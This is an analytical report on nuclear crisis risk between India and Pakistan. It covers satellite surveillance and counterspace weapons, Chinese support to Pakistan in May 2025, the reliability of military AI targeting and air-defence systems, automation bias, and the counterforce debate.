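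By June 2026, Pakistan had launched six Earth-observation satellites in 16 months, nearly as many as in all its earlier history, according to The Week's *Built to watch India?* (2026). Pakistan describes them as tools for farming and disaster management, but a satellite that can map crops can also photograph an army camp. The orbit of PRSC-EO3, launched from China in April 2026, concentrates its coverage on a region that includes Pakistan, northern India and Kashmir.

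### Losing sight at the worst moment

If India's radar satellites stopped sending images during a war, Indian officers could no longer check from space whether Pakistani missile units had left their garrisons. They would have to wait for other information or assume the worst. Pakistan might have interfered with the satellites only to hide some aircraft, yet India could conclude that it was hiding preparations for a nuclear strike. Pakistan would face the same problem if it lost Chinese images it had come to rely on.

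An attack on satellites would be less dangerous between India and Pakistan than between the United States and Russia, which use satellites to detect missile launches by their heat. Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have such satellites, so an attack would not suddenly remove their main warning of incoming missiles. They would lose the slower warning that comes from watching bases and roads by satellite.

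Satellites also fail without anyone attacking them. Bhatt said that in May 2025 only four NavIC satellites were fully working, and one of them was down to its last atomic clock. If that clock had stopped on the night of 9 May, India's navigation system would have dropped below its minimum of four satellites during an exchange of missiles, and Indian officers would have suspected jamming or hacking. NavIC did fall below the minimum by March 2026, but in peacetime. Space weather can do similar damage, and a solar storm affected one Indian observation satellite in May 2024.

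Engineers can often tell interference from a malfunction. Jamming of navigation signals usually affects one area, whereas a failed satellite is lost to users everywhere. But a competent hacker could make sabotage look like a broken part. According to a commentary in South Asian Voices, no clear norms define an act of war in space, so even leaders who correctly identified interference would not know how serious the other side meant it to be.

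Entanglement makes the decision harder still. Neither government says which satellites would carry nuclear orders. India's air force uses GSAT-7A to coordinate its operations, and some of its aircraft probably have a nuclear role. If Pakistan jammed that satellite to disrupt a conventional raid, Indian commanders might wonder whether it was trying to cut them off from their nuclear squadrons. Since 2024, the board that regulates all space activity in Pakistan has worked under the National Command Authority, the nuclear command body. This gives Indian planners a reason to suspect that Pakistani satellites carry nuclear orders, though it doesn't show that they do.

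### Mission Shakti

On 27 March 2019, in a test called Mission Shakti, India became the fourth country, after the United States, Russia and China, to destroy a satellite with a missile. A first attempt that February had failed, according to The Wire. The second missile, a three-stage interceptor launched from an island off India's east coast, hit Microsat-R, a 740 kg Indian satellite that had been in orbit for two months. Officials gave the altitude as 283 km.

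India chose a low orbit so that air resistance would soon bring the wreckage down. The head of its Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), G. Satheesh Reddy, said all of it would be gone in 45 days. American sensors at first tracked more than 400 fragments, according to NASA figures in a 2019 press digest from DRDO. Marco Langbroek, an independent satellite tracker, followed 125 of the larger pieces. Main Engine Cut Off's *Mission Shakti, 9 Months Later* (2019) reported that more than 70 per cent of these were still in orbit after 45 days and 18 remained after nine months.

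The collision had thrown some fragments into long, oval orbits. On each orbit, nine of the last 18 climbed above 1,000 km, passing through altitudes that many working satellites use, then dipped below 280 km, where the thin air gradually slowed them.

NASA called the test a "terrible, terrible thing" that endangered astronauts on the International Space Station, and Russia's defence ministry warned of a threat to the station, according to another DRDO press digest. An Indian missile expert dismissed NASA's later debris count as a "malicious campaign". China's 2007 test was much worse. It destroyed a satellite at 865 km, where the air is so thin that many of the about 2,000 fragments it produced would take far longer to fall.

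Scholz argues that India wanted above all to show China that it could threaten satellites too. Indian officials also feared that other countries might agree to ban such tests before India had carried one out, leaving China with a weapon that India could not develop. The test took place during a parliamentary election campaign, so Modi also had a domestic reason for it. *India announces virtual moratorium on A-SAT tests* (Thapar and Chaudhary, 2019) reports that the government afterwards indicated it would not test again and claimed that its missile could reach satellites 1,000 km up. India has not demonstrated this, but if the claim is true, the missile could reach most imaging satellites, including Pakistan's, though not communications satellites at 36,000 km.

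### Why jamming is likelier than destruction

Nobody has destroyed an enemy's satellite in a war. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* finds that countries at war are using only non-destructive counterspace methods, although 13 countries are developing counterspace weapons of some kind. The 13 include India but not Pakistan, though Pakistan would not need a space weapon to jam navigation signals over its own bases.

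A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a satellite uses. Signals from orbit are very weak when they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter can drown them out over a limited area, and service returns when the operator switches the jammer off. A ground-based laser can dazzle a satellite's camera by flooding the sensor with light as the satellite passes. Both methods are cheaper than a missile and easier to deny, and neither scatters debris through orbits that the attacker's own satellites use. Of the 6,904 pieces of debris that trackers have catalogued from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian anti-satellite tests, 2,773 are still in orbit.

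Bhatt said India lacks dedicated capacity in two frequency bands that are important for resisting jamming, which would have left some military links vulnerable in May 2025. Satellite navigation is harder to block because a receiver can use several systems. Business Standard's *The next war could begin in orbit* (2026) relays a suggestion that Iran made its missiles more accurate by using signals from BeiDou, and perhaps from Russia's system, alongside GPS. To confuse such missiles, a defender would have to jam all the systems they used, including any that its own forces were using nearby.

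Counterspace methods meant to do no lasting harm are safer than missiles only if they work as intended. A laser set too high can permanently damage a sensor, and the satellite's owner could not know whether the damage was deliberate. When Russia hacked the Viasat satellite network at the start of its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it also cut off users elsewhere in Europe. Commanders may also use jamming early in a crisis because it seems mild. If so, interference with satellites could become common long before either side knows how much the other will tolerate.

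### China's advantage over India

Pakistan has few means of threatening Indian satellites, but China has many. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) says the Chinese military can draw on more than 510 satellites capable of surveillance. It also lists an operational missile for attacking satellites in low orbit, ground-based lasers that can damage sensors, and regular exercises with jammers. The Space Force competes for budgets and for influence against China, so its judgements about Chinese intentions deserve more caution than its count of satellites.

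Nishant Rajeev, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, argued in 2025 that this imbalance could spread a border conflict. India depends on a few large satellites, which China could jam or dazzle without destroying anything. India has no proven way to do the same to Chinese satellites. It could shoot one down, a far more serious act, or retaliate somewhere it has an advantage, such as the Indian Ocean. Either response would widen a local clash in the Himalayas. China already placed four anti-satellite jammers near the border in October 2020, during a standoff in which soldiers had died.

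Rajeev may underrate India's other choices. India could accept a temporary loss, turn to images from the United States or use its ordinary electronic warfare units, whose effectiveness against satellites is unknown. But these options would be slower or less certain, and work on the 52 new satellites that would spread the risk has barely begun. While India has few satellites, losing one will matter more and put its leaders under greater pressure to respond.

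### What China did for Pakistan in May 2025

Ashok Kumar made the first detailed allegation of Chinese space support later that May. He heads the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies (CENJOWS), a think tank under India's defence ministry. In an interview published by The Japan Times, he said China had helped Pakistan rearrange its radars and air defences to detect Indian deployments. He also said China had helped Pakistan adjust its satellite coverage of India in the 15 days between the Pahalgam attack and India's first strikes.

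In July Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, the Indian army's deputy chief, said that during the hotline talks Pakistan told India it knew a particular Indian "vector", apparently a weapon, was "primed and ready for action", and asked India to pull it back. Singh concluded that Pakistan "was getting live inputs from China", according to The Week's *China used India-Pak conflict as 'live lab'* (2025).

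If Singh's account of the call is accurate, Pakistan had either learned something about Indian preparations or guessed well. His account does not show that China was the source. In his August 2026 lecture, Chauhan said that India could not establish whether China had passed on targeting data in real time, and that claiming it had would be "speculation". The Wire reported that he accepted that Pakistan had noticed when India moved BrahMos units, but said the information could have come from satellites or human agents. He also pointed out that anyone can buy satellite images from American or Chinese companies.

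Some of Chauhan's evidence suggests that China was not giving Pakistan a good live feed. Pakistani briefings placed an Indian aircraft carrier group 100 to 200 nautical miles from its true position. Pakistan also searched for images of damage after the ceasefire, which would be odd if China had been supplying them steadily. Neither point is decisive, because ships are harder to track than bases and China could have shared some kinds of information and not others.

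Both generals had reasons for their emphasis. Singh was arguing that India should invest quickly in surveillance. Chauhan spoke less than a month before President Xi Jinping was due to visit India for a summit, while the two governments were trying to repair relations.

China denied direct involvement, according to Chopra. But in May 2026, Chinese state television broadcast accounts from Chinese engineers who said they had given the Pakistani air force on-site support during the fighting. India's foreign ministry said the accounts confirmed what it already knew. Chauhan called the support normal contract work, of the kind Russian, French and Israeli engineers do in India.

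Other writers say BeiDou supplied tracking and targeting data. BeiDou is unlikely to have found the targets, because a navigation system provides users with their own positions and does not observe other objects. It can also carry short messages, so it might have relayed coordinates collected by other sensors. Pakistan certainly had Chinese weapons, technical help and access to Chinese navigation signals. It may well have received Chinese satellite images before or during the fighting. Nobody has published evidence that China guided attacks as they happened.

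### Satellites that belong to someone else

In a future war, an Indian commander might believe that a Chinese satellite was helping Pakistan aim its missiles. Destroying the satellite would be an attack on a third nuclear-armed state. Dazzling it would be milder, but China might still see that as opening a second front. India could instead try to disrupt the link on the ground. Bhatt says China runs satellite control stations near Islamabad, and Rajeev thinks India might consider Chinese facilities in Pakistan fair targets for jamming or hacking if they were helping China's military. A missile strike on such a station could kill Chinese staff.

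To decide whether to attack a Chinese satellite link, India would need to know what the satellite is doing. Chinese satellites pass over India every day for China's own purposes, and more than a year after the event, India's generals still disagreed about what the satellites had done for Pakistan. In a crisis, India might attack a link that Pakistan was not using, or hold back and let China take part without consequences.

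The same problem applies to India's suppliers. Pakistan or China could argue that a Western company selling pictures of Pakistani air bases had joined the war. Russia already takes this position over Ukraine, and told international regulators in 2025 that it considered European satellites aiding Ukraine's military "legitimate targets". According to the U.S. Space Force, in May 2026 Russia moved four military satellites close to a commercial radar satellite that Ukraine uses. India also has satellite monitoring stations in Vietnam, Indonesia and Mauritius. Rajeev warns that China might jam or hack them, which would involve countries with no part in the dispute.

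### The supplier's leverage

Governments that rely on another country's satellites also worry about losing access to them. Many Indians believe that the United States denied India GPS during the 1999 Kargil war. Scholz finds no public source that proves this, and thinks it more likely that Washington refused access to the more accurate military signal. Pakistani strategists have a different grievance from the war, over reports cited by South Asian Voices that the United States gave India satellite help in intercepting calls between senior Pakistani commanders. India later built its own navigation system, NavIC. Pakistan adopted China's BeiDou in 2014 and is the only foreign country allowed to use its restricted military service.

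Pakistan has exchanged its earlier dependence for dependence on China, which could withhold signals or images if it wanted a war to stop. BeiDou's two-way messaging can also reveal the user's location. India gained access to real-time American satellite data through an agreement in October 2020. Muhammad Waqas Haider, a former Pakistani air force officer, wrote in Asia Times that India still relied heavily on American commercial images in 2025, including to assess the damage from its strikes. Indian support for home-built satellites strengthened when President Trump claimed credit for the ceasefire and grew closer to Munir.

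A supplier could use this leverage to calm a crisis, for instance by delaying the images an air force needs before its next strikes. But a government that expects to lose access to images has a reason to attack before that happens. Haider also warns that borrowed satellites give a third power "a seat inside a bilateral nuclear rivalry". Pakistan could take an American company's sale of images as a sign that Washington supported an Indian attack, even if no American official had considered the matter.

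### Whether seeing more calms a crisis

Satellites can also prevent escalation by showing a frightened government that the attack it expects is not coming. Regular pictures of quiet garrisons and empty railway sidings would be good evidence that neither India nor Pakistan was preparing an invasion. Satellites can give early warning of real troop movements as well. Scholz describes how Chinese troops moved into disputed parts of the Galwan Valley, in the Himalayas, in 2020 without India noticing in time. Better satellite coverage could have revealed the movement sooner, and early action might have prevented the deadly clash that followed.

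Haider sees the opposite danger, that commanders who can watch an enemy almost in real time and hit what they see within minutes are tempted to strike before the target moves. The temptation would be most serious if the targets were mobile nuclear launchers.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to events that unfold at different speeds. An army takes days to mobilise, so an image every few hours is enough to show that it has not done so. A cruise missile or drone can be launched minutes after the last satellite has passed, so satellite images cannot rule out such a launch. Reassurance also requires more frequent coverage than either country has, whereas an attacker may need only one good image.

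Singh's account of the hotline call suggests another use for satellite intelligence. If his account is correct, Pakistan learned that an Indian weapon was ready to fire and asked India to withdraw it instead of attacking first. Singh treated this as a warning about Chinese spying and a reason for India to catch up. Hiding its weapons better would make the Indian army safer from attack, but next time Pakistan might not know that a weapon was ready and so would not call to ask for its withdrawal.

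## AI in intelligence, targeting and command

Satellites, drones and radio intercepts supply more data than analysts can read during a four-day war, so armies are using decision-support systems to do much of the sorting. This software filters intelligence, ranks targets or suggests actions, while a person formally makes the decision. It also appeals to armies because it needs fewer staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using a system called Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war.

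India says it used AI software against Pakistan in May 2025. How much such software adds to nuclear danger depends on where errors enter the process and whether anyone catches them.

### From a radio signal to a strike

If a Pakistani radar near the border switches on during a crisis, an Indian listening post may pick up the signal. AI can help at this collection stage by separating a faint signal from noise or by flagging the few satellite images in which something has moved. It cannot report what no sensor detected, so a unit that keeps its transmitters off stays hidden. A cheap transmitter in an empty field may also pass for a radar.

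Fusion software then tries to match the signal with drone video and a satellite image from earlier in the day. A correct match turns several vague clues into one location, but an error may cause the software to count one vehicle twice or treat two reports from the same drone as independent confirmation.

Next the software classifies the object by comparing it with stored examples and returns a label such as "air defence radar" with a confidence score. It does worst on things that rarely appear in those examples, such as new equipment or a unit that has changed its habits. In South Asia the most dangerous mistake would be confusing a purely conventional missile unit with one that also has a nuclear role, since the two may look the same on any sensor.

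The software ranks targets by criteria that people set. If those criteria favor destroying long-range missiles, software working as its designers intended will put nuclear-capable launchers at the top of the list unless someone has excluded them.

A recommendation pairs the target with a weapon and a time. A language model might also summarise the case for the commander in a fluent paragraph. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that AI errors now tend to be plausible rather than obvious, and a short summary can easily leave out doubts about earlier steps.

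Finally, an officer approves or rejects the strike, and may see only one line on a screen summarising five sets of judgements. If each of the five steps were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated, all five would be right only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). An officer who saw only the last step's score would greatly overestimate the reliability of the whole chain.

### What India used in May 2025

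Most public information about India's software comes from a single press briefing on 6 October 2025 by Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had run the army's information systems during the fighting. He said the army had used about 23 applications to build a shared picture of operations, intelligence and logistics. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) reports that AI fused data from many sensors and that small language models helped to collate and analyse it. The tools also reviewed the previous three hours of fighting and drew heat maps to help commanders decide where to send resources. A weather application forecast winds inside Pakistan so that long-range artillery could aim better.

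Sahni's best-known claim was that the system was more than 94 per cent accurate. According to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, he said India had spent 26 years recording Pakistani radio and radar emissions, where each piece of equipment moved and which unit it belonged to. To achieve this accuracy, he said, the army combined a model built on those records with live feeds to work out where "a gun or missile unit" would be along the border.

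Sahni described the data but not the test, so it is unclear how many predictions the army checked, how close a prediction had to be to count as correct, or whether the figure accounts for units the system missed entirely. A model could correctly place 94 of the 100 radars it knew about and still miss dozens that stayed silent. Including radars and headquarters that rarely move would also raise the score without showing that the system could track a mobile launcher. Rediff quotes a looser figure from the same briefing, "over 90 per cent". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says* reports that Sahni, when asked whether AI had located Pakistani infantry, spoke only of "reasonably assured models" used alongside satellite tracking and live feeds.

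Even if the 94 per cent figure is right, six in every hundred locations would be wrong. A shell fired at a wrong location may land in an empty field and only waste ammunition, but if it hits a nuclear-capable missile unit, it could look like an attack on Pakistan's arsenal.

India's accurate strikes are also weak evidence that its AI was accurate, though they are good evidence that its missiles were. The Stimson Center concludes that India showed it could hit targets precisely across large parts of Pakistan. But the best-documented hits were on air bases and militant headquarters, fixed sites that India could have found on commercial satellite images years earlier.

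Sahni also said a human stayed "in the loop" throughout, meaning that people took part in every decision the software supported. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation* reports that he said AI shortened the army's "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. He did not say how long officers had to check a recommendation, or how often they rejected one.

### Akashteer

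Akashteer is the Indian army's air defence control network. It combines tracks from many radars into one picture of the sky, which it shares with control rooms and gun crews. It also connects to the air force's equivalent network, IACCS, and the navy's, TRIGUN. A crew can therefore learn of a drone before its own radar detects it, and is less likely to fire at an Indian aircraft.

Official claims for Akashteer's performance are sweeping. *Akashteer*, a release from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), said the network "intercepted and neutralised every inbound projectile" on the night of 9 May. *Akashteer didn't roar or flash*, an Indian news agency report by Anil Bhatt (2025), credited the system with "100 per cent accuracy" and quoted a major who had supervised its operation. The major's description of a system that did not roar or flash, but listened, calculated and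 struck, is almost word for word the same as PIB's, so the two accounts are clearly not independent. Bharat Electronics, which built Akashteer under a contract worth ₹1,982 crore, said the system had performed beyond its users' expectations, according to The Hitavada's *BEL's Akashteer proves its mettle*.

The claim that India stopped every Pakistani drone and missile cannot be right, because India admitted limited damage at four sites. The lack of visible damage at Indian bases is good support for the weaker claim that most of them failed. Akashteer's contribution is hard to judge, because India has not published how many objects the network tracked, how many its crews shot down, or how many missed or crashed without being intercepted. The trade magazine DefStrat says the army had received just over 100 of a planned 455 units by early 2025, so much of the force was fighting without it. DefStrat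 also describes the air force's IACCS, rather than Akashteer, as the main decision-making node.

It is also unclear whether Akashteer uses AI. The PIB release calls it "automated" and mentions neither AI nor swarm drones. The Week's *India's 'Akashteer' air defence system* (2025) credited it with an "AI command cloud" and its own swarm drones, and a commentary in South Asian Voices called it fully AI-powered. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) distinguishes software that follows if/then rules from machine learning, which finds patterns in data. Fixed rules are enough to merge radar tracks, and engineers can inspect them in advance. A machine-learning model may cope better with messy signals, but its mistakes are harder to foresee. Pakistani planners who relied on the press coverage might prepare for Indian weapons that fire on their own.

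DefStrat says the IACCS network assigned threats, suggested interceptors and enabled "automated weapons release permissions". The phrase could mean that software quickly passed on an officer's permission to fire, or that it granted the permission itself. Automatic fire at a small drone might do little harm, but at a larger target it could bring down an airliner or one of India's own jets.

### Pakistan's military AI

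In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a collection of essays by South Asian and outside experts, Topychkanov (2020) called India's progress in military AI modest and Pakistan's "even less visible".

Pakistan's air force set up its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing the same year. According to South Asian Voices, the centre works on automatic threat recognition, data fusion and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which software adapts to enemy signals as they change. Saima Sial, a Pakistani analyst writing for CISS, says the army introduced a course on cognitive electronic warfare in 2020 and opened its Army Centre of Emerging Technologies in 2022.

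In February 2026, Pakistan's air force held the exercise Golden Eagle, in which crewed aircraft operated with strike drones and loitering munitions under simulated electronic attack. *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (Sahar Khan, 2026) describes the exercise as focused on AI-enabled operations. The exercise shows what Pakistan is training for, but it is limited evidence of wartime performance because air forces design their own exercises and usually expect them to succeed.

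Pakistan's use of AI in May 2025 is less certain. *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia* (Sareen, 2025) found no conclusive evidence that Pakistan used AI widely in combat. Sareen, an Indian academic, relies heavily on Indian official and press claims and presents India's AI as decisive, so the comparison probably overstates India's advantage. Some Indian politicians suspect that Pakistan had Chinese AI support. South Asian Voices found signs of research exchanges between the Pakistan Air Force's AI centre and China, but no signs of shared operational systems or live data links.

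### A model for the Indian armed forces

At his October 2025 briefing, Sahni promised a large language model designed for military use. He said it would be fully functional in about six months, after testing. On 27 October 2026 Sarvam, a private Indian AI developer, announced an agreement with Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, which coordinates the army, navy and air force. The agreement runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026).

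IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) says the defence ministry's priorities for military AI include decision support, target acquisition and data fusion, with human oversight of operational decisions. A separate Sarvam division will do the work, using models such as Sarvam 105B. Some of the work may be routine, since Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) also lists research, training and knowledge management.

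Indian supporters of such projects focus mostly on who owns the software. In *Algorithms are the new ammunition. Atmanirbharta now means owning the code* (2026; *atmanirbharta* means self-reliance), the civil servant Manish Ranjan warns that a foreign supplier could withhold or switch off imported software during a crisis. He calls an imported algorithm "a loyalty you cannot inspect" and points to American-style controls on advanced chips as a sign that access can end quickly.

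Owning the code would reduce that risk, but an Indian model can misread a radar signal as easily as a foreign one. It may also reproduce the Indian army's assumptions about Pakistan if the army supplies most of its training data. Ranjan also wants the forces to test, wargame and update their algorithms regularly, which would do more for crisis stability than having an Indian developer.

Using one supplier could also introduce the same flaw into all three services at once. IANS reports that they will have access to the same foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. This lets the navy learn from an army project, but if a shared flaw led analysts in different services to the same wrong conclusion, they would seem to confirm each other.

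### The officer who approves

Human approval protects against these errors only if the human is willing and able to disagree with the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. An air defence officer might fire at an airliner because the screen labels it hostile, or ignore a strange report from a border post because the screen shows nothing.

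More accurate software can make the problem worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a research review that found more of these errors among people whose aid was consistently very accurate than among those whose aid varied in accuracy. An officer who has seen the system get a thousand tracks right has little reason to check the next one. Time pressure, heavy workloads and high stakes add to the bias, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), and all three were present on the night of 9 May.

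People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct information from a system. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that reading. Telling officers to distrust their screens would therefore replace one kind of error with another. They need to know when the system is likely to be wrong, and they can learn this only from honestly reported test results.

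Training may reduce automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found that 236 American military cadets were less prone to it than comparable members of the public. But Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the American military, let alone of Indian or Pakistani crews.

### How often an alarm would be right

A system that detects almost every attack can still be wrong most of the times it sounds. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Divide time into alert periods of equal length, and suppose that one period in 10,000 contains a real attack. A detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of peaceful periods. Over 10,000 periods, the expected results are:

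Real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

False alarms: 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10

Share of alarms that are real: 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9 per cent

About ten out of every eleven alarms are false because there are so many more peaceful periods in which to make a mistake. Yet the detector is right in 99.9 per cent of all periods. A single accuracy figure, like the Indian army's 94 per cent, is therefore little help in judging how far to trust a particular warning.

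The answer also changes with the situation, as these further illustrative cases show. The detector still catches 99 per cent of attacks in each.

| Situation | Periods with a real attack | Peaceful periods with a false alarm | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Peacetime, with better software | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% |
| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% |
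| Crisis, with jamming and many drones | 1 in 100 | 2% | 33% |

An alarm is more credible in a crisis because an attack is more likely. But drones, decoys and jamming are also more common in a crisis and can raise the false-alarm rate, so the officer on duty does not know which row of the table applies.

A second detector helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If a second detector with the same error rates also sounded an alarm in peacetime, the chance of a real attack would rise from 9 to 99 per cent. If both detectors used the same radar feed or the same underlying model, the second alarm might add almost no evidence.

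*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) relays the argument that AI could improve early warning by reducing both false alarms and missed attacks. This improvement would be difficult to prove before relying on the system. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train it on simulated data because there is no large record of nuclear attacks. Any false-alarm rate they quoted would depend on how well the simulation matched a real crisis.

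In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were incoming. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. Horowitz worries that a military confident in its AI might remove the watch officer, or that a future officer might accept a false warning without questioning it.

### Less time to decide, or more?

Speed is the most common objection to military AI in South Asia. Sahar Khan argues that automated air defence and AI-assisted targeting could leave commanders only seconds to verify a threat, so that retaliation outpaces political leaders. South Asian Voices warns that a single false positive could trigger retaliation "at machine speed". This would require a system that can retaliate without a human order, and neither India nor Pakistan is known to have one. But India's commanders want to move faster. Air Marshal Ashutosh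 Dixit, then chief of the Integrated Defence Staff, said in June 2025 that whoever observes, decides and acts fastest would win future wars. His headquarters later signed the agreement with Sarvam.

Sial argues against automation by citing the BrahMos missile that India fired by mistake in 2022, saying the result could have been catastrophic if Pakistan's defences had been able to respond on their own. The outcome would have depended on the kind of response. An automatic interceptor might have destroyed the missile harmlessly, or hit one of the airliners near its path. Automatic retaliation against an Indian base would have started fighting between the two countries because of a maintenance error.

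Faster analysis can also leave people more time to think. In the earlier example of a BrahMos fired from 300 km, the defender had 1 minute 46 seconds left after taking a minute to identify the missile and completing other steps. Software that identified the missile in 10 seconds would raise this to 2 minutes 36 seconds. Sial noted in her chapter of Topychkanov's volume that the Cold War superpowers were interested in AI partly because it might give leaders more time to consider a response.

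Even perfect software could not determine whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* reports a Pakistani claim that in 2025 the country's military had only 30 to 45 seconds to make that judgment about incoming BrahMos missiles. Pakistani officials have an interest in making India's strikes look reckless. But if the claim is accurate, AI could have confirmed in that time only that the missiles were BrahMos.

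Governments make most decisions in a crisis when no missile is in the air. India launched its first strikes 15 days after the Pahalgam attack, and a faster computer would not have forced it to act sooner. AI matters more once the shooting has started. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite reports that in the American war against Iran, software got targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States hit thousands of targets in a short time. About 19 and a half hours passed between Vance's call to Modi and the ceasefire of 10 May 2025. With similar software and enough missiles, India could have carried out many more strikes in that time, while phone calls between governments would have taken just as long.

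Better information could also help outside powers. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* notes that satellite images helped them check both sides' claims in 2019 and adjust their diplomacy. The danger is greatest if commanders use all the time AI saves to attack sooner. A government could instead keep its old deadlines and use the extra minutes to look for mistakes, but it would have to trust its opponent not to use the time saved to act first.

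### AI in nuclear command and control

Little is publicly known about AI in either country's nuclear command. The most specific evidence concerns Pakistan and is several years old. Sial's 2020 chapter quotes a description of a "fully automated" support system that lets leaders at Pakistan's National Command Centre monitor all strategic assets around the clock. "Automated" may mean only that the system displays reports without anyone typing them in. Nothing in the description suggests that it can choose a target or order a launch.

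Sial had also visited the Strategic Plans Division, where she saw electronic systems controlling access to the buildings. She writes that strategic organisations use retina scans and facial recognition for this purpose. The best first-hand evidence of AI in Pakistan's nuclear establishment therefore concerns access to buildings.

Contributors to Topychkanov's volume did not expect AI to cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future, because the armed forces had adopted little of it. They were more concerned about false alarms from immature warning systems. Conventional forces have adopted much more AI since then. Khan judged in March 2026 that AI is "not yet running nuclear launch systems in South Asia". Outsiders cannot inspect the systems to confirm this, but neither government has shown support for letting AI run them.

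AI outside the command system could still affect a nuclear decision. For example, software used for conventional military intelligence might wrongly label a convoy as a nuclear missile unit leaving its garrison. By the time the report reached the prime minister, it might present the label as fact and omit the model's 70 per cent confidence score.

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to take risks with nuclear AI depends on how sure it is that its weapons would survive a first strike. By that reasoning, Pakistan would be more tempted than India, because it has fewer places to hide its forces and borders a much larger enemy. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter because it feared losing its leaders. Most accounts suggest that if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. There is no evidence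 that Pakistan plans anything similar, though an Indian missile that landed a kilometre from its nuclear headquarters gave it a reason to consider the risk of losing its own leaders.

Sial suggests that AI-enhanced warning could lead India to adopt launch on warning, firing before incoming missiles land. This would break with India's declared policy of retaliating only after an attack. Launch on warning also normally relies on missile-warning satellites, which India is not known to have.

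Pakistan stores its warheads separately, which currently limits the harm a false alarm could do. That protection will weaken if Pakistan puts nuclear missiles on submarines, because crews at sea cannot store the warheads separately, as Sial pointed out in 2020.

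## Finding and destroying nuclear forces

Because Pakistan stores warheads separately, it also needs time to get its weapons ready. An attack before then could catch many of them in known garrisons and storage sites. Analysts trace the gravest danger from new technology to this weakness. Better sensors, AI analysis, accurate missiles and missile defence might together convince Pakistan's leaders that India could destroy their arsenal. They might then scatter their weapons early in a crisis, let local commanders decide when to fire, or use them before losing them.

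### The case that India is tempted

In the *International Security* article *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), the political scientists Clary and Narang argued that India was probably developing ways to destroy Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons. They doubted that India would answer a Nasr missile fired at its troops by killing millions of civilians in Pakistani cities. A small nuclear reply would be more believable, but Pakistan would still have its long-range missiles and could then destroy an Indian city. A strike on those missiles, of which there were perhaps several dozen, would count as massive retaliation without being aimed at cities. It would also free India to fight whatever conventional war it wanted.

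If Pakistan expected such a strike, it would have reason to fire everything at once, so India would want to attack before Pakistan had fired. Clary and Narang think this explains why some Indian officials have tried to loosen the country's no-first-use policy. Shivshankar Menon, India's national security adviser until 2014, wrote in a 2016 book of a "potential gray area" in which India might strike first if it were certain that an enemy was about to launch. He also wrote that Pakistani use of tactical weapons would free India to carry out a "comprehensive first strike". B.S. Nagal, a retired general who had commanded India's nuclear forces, argued publicly that India should be able to find, track and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they were used.

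India's equipment had changed too. Its best imaging satellite could show details about 6 metres across in 2003 and 0.65 metres across by 2018, enough to tell one type of missile from another. New Israeli drones could circle over almost any part of Pakistan. Former officials told Narang that some Indian nuclear weapons were ready for release within minutes, which would let India attack with few visible preparations.

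Clary and Narang did not think India could disarm Pakistan. They gave India only a modest chance of destroying even the arsenal Pakistan had at the time, and thought that trying to acquire the ability would make every crisis more dangerous.

### An Indian rebuttal

In *India and Counterforce*, Rajagopalan (2020) objects that Clary and Narang sometimes say India is tempted by counterforce and at other times say it is deliberately building the means for a first strike. Having the means to hit nuclear forces would not break India's no-first-use pledge, because India could aim its retaliation at any missiles Pakistan had left.

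Rajagopalan, a professor at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, also finds the quotations misleading. Menon's book defends no first use, and Menon said in a 2016 interview that he had not heard a credible scenario that would require India to use nuclear weapons first. If anything, retired officers' calls for a new doctrine show that the old one still stands. Officials had restated the pledge at least 20 times in the previous decade.

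The equipment may have simpler explanations. India brought forward the launch of one radar satellite after the 2008 Mumbai attack so that it could watch for militants. Government weapons scientists gain prestige from accurate missiles whether or not India's strategy requires them.

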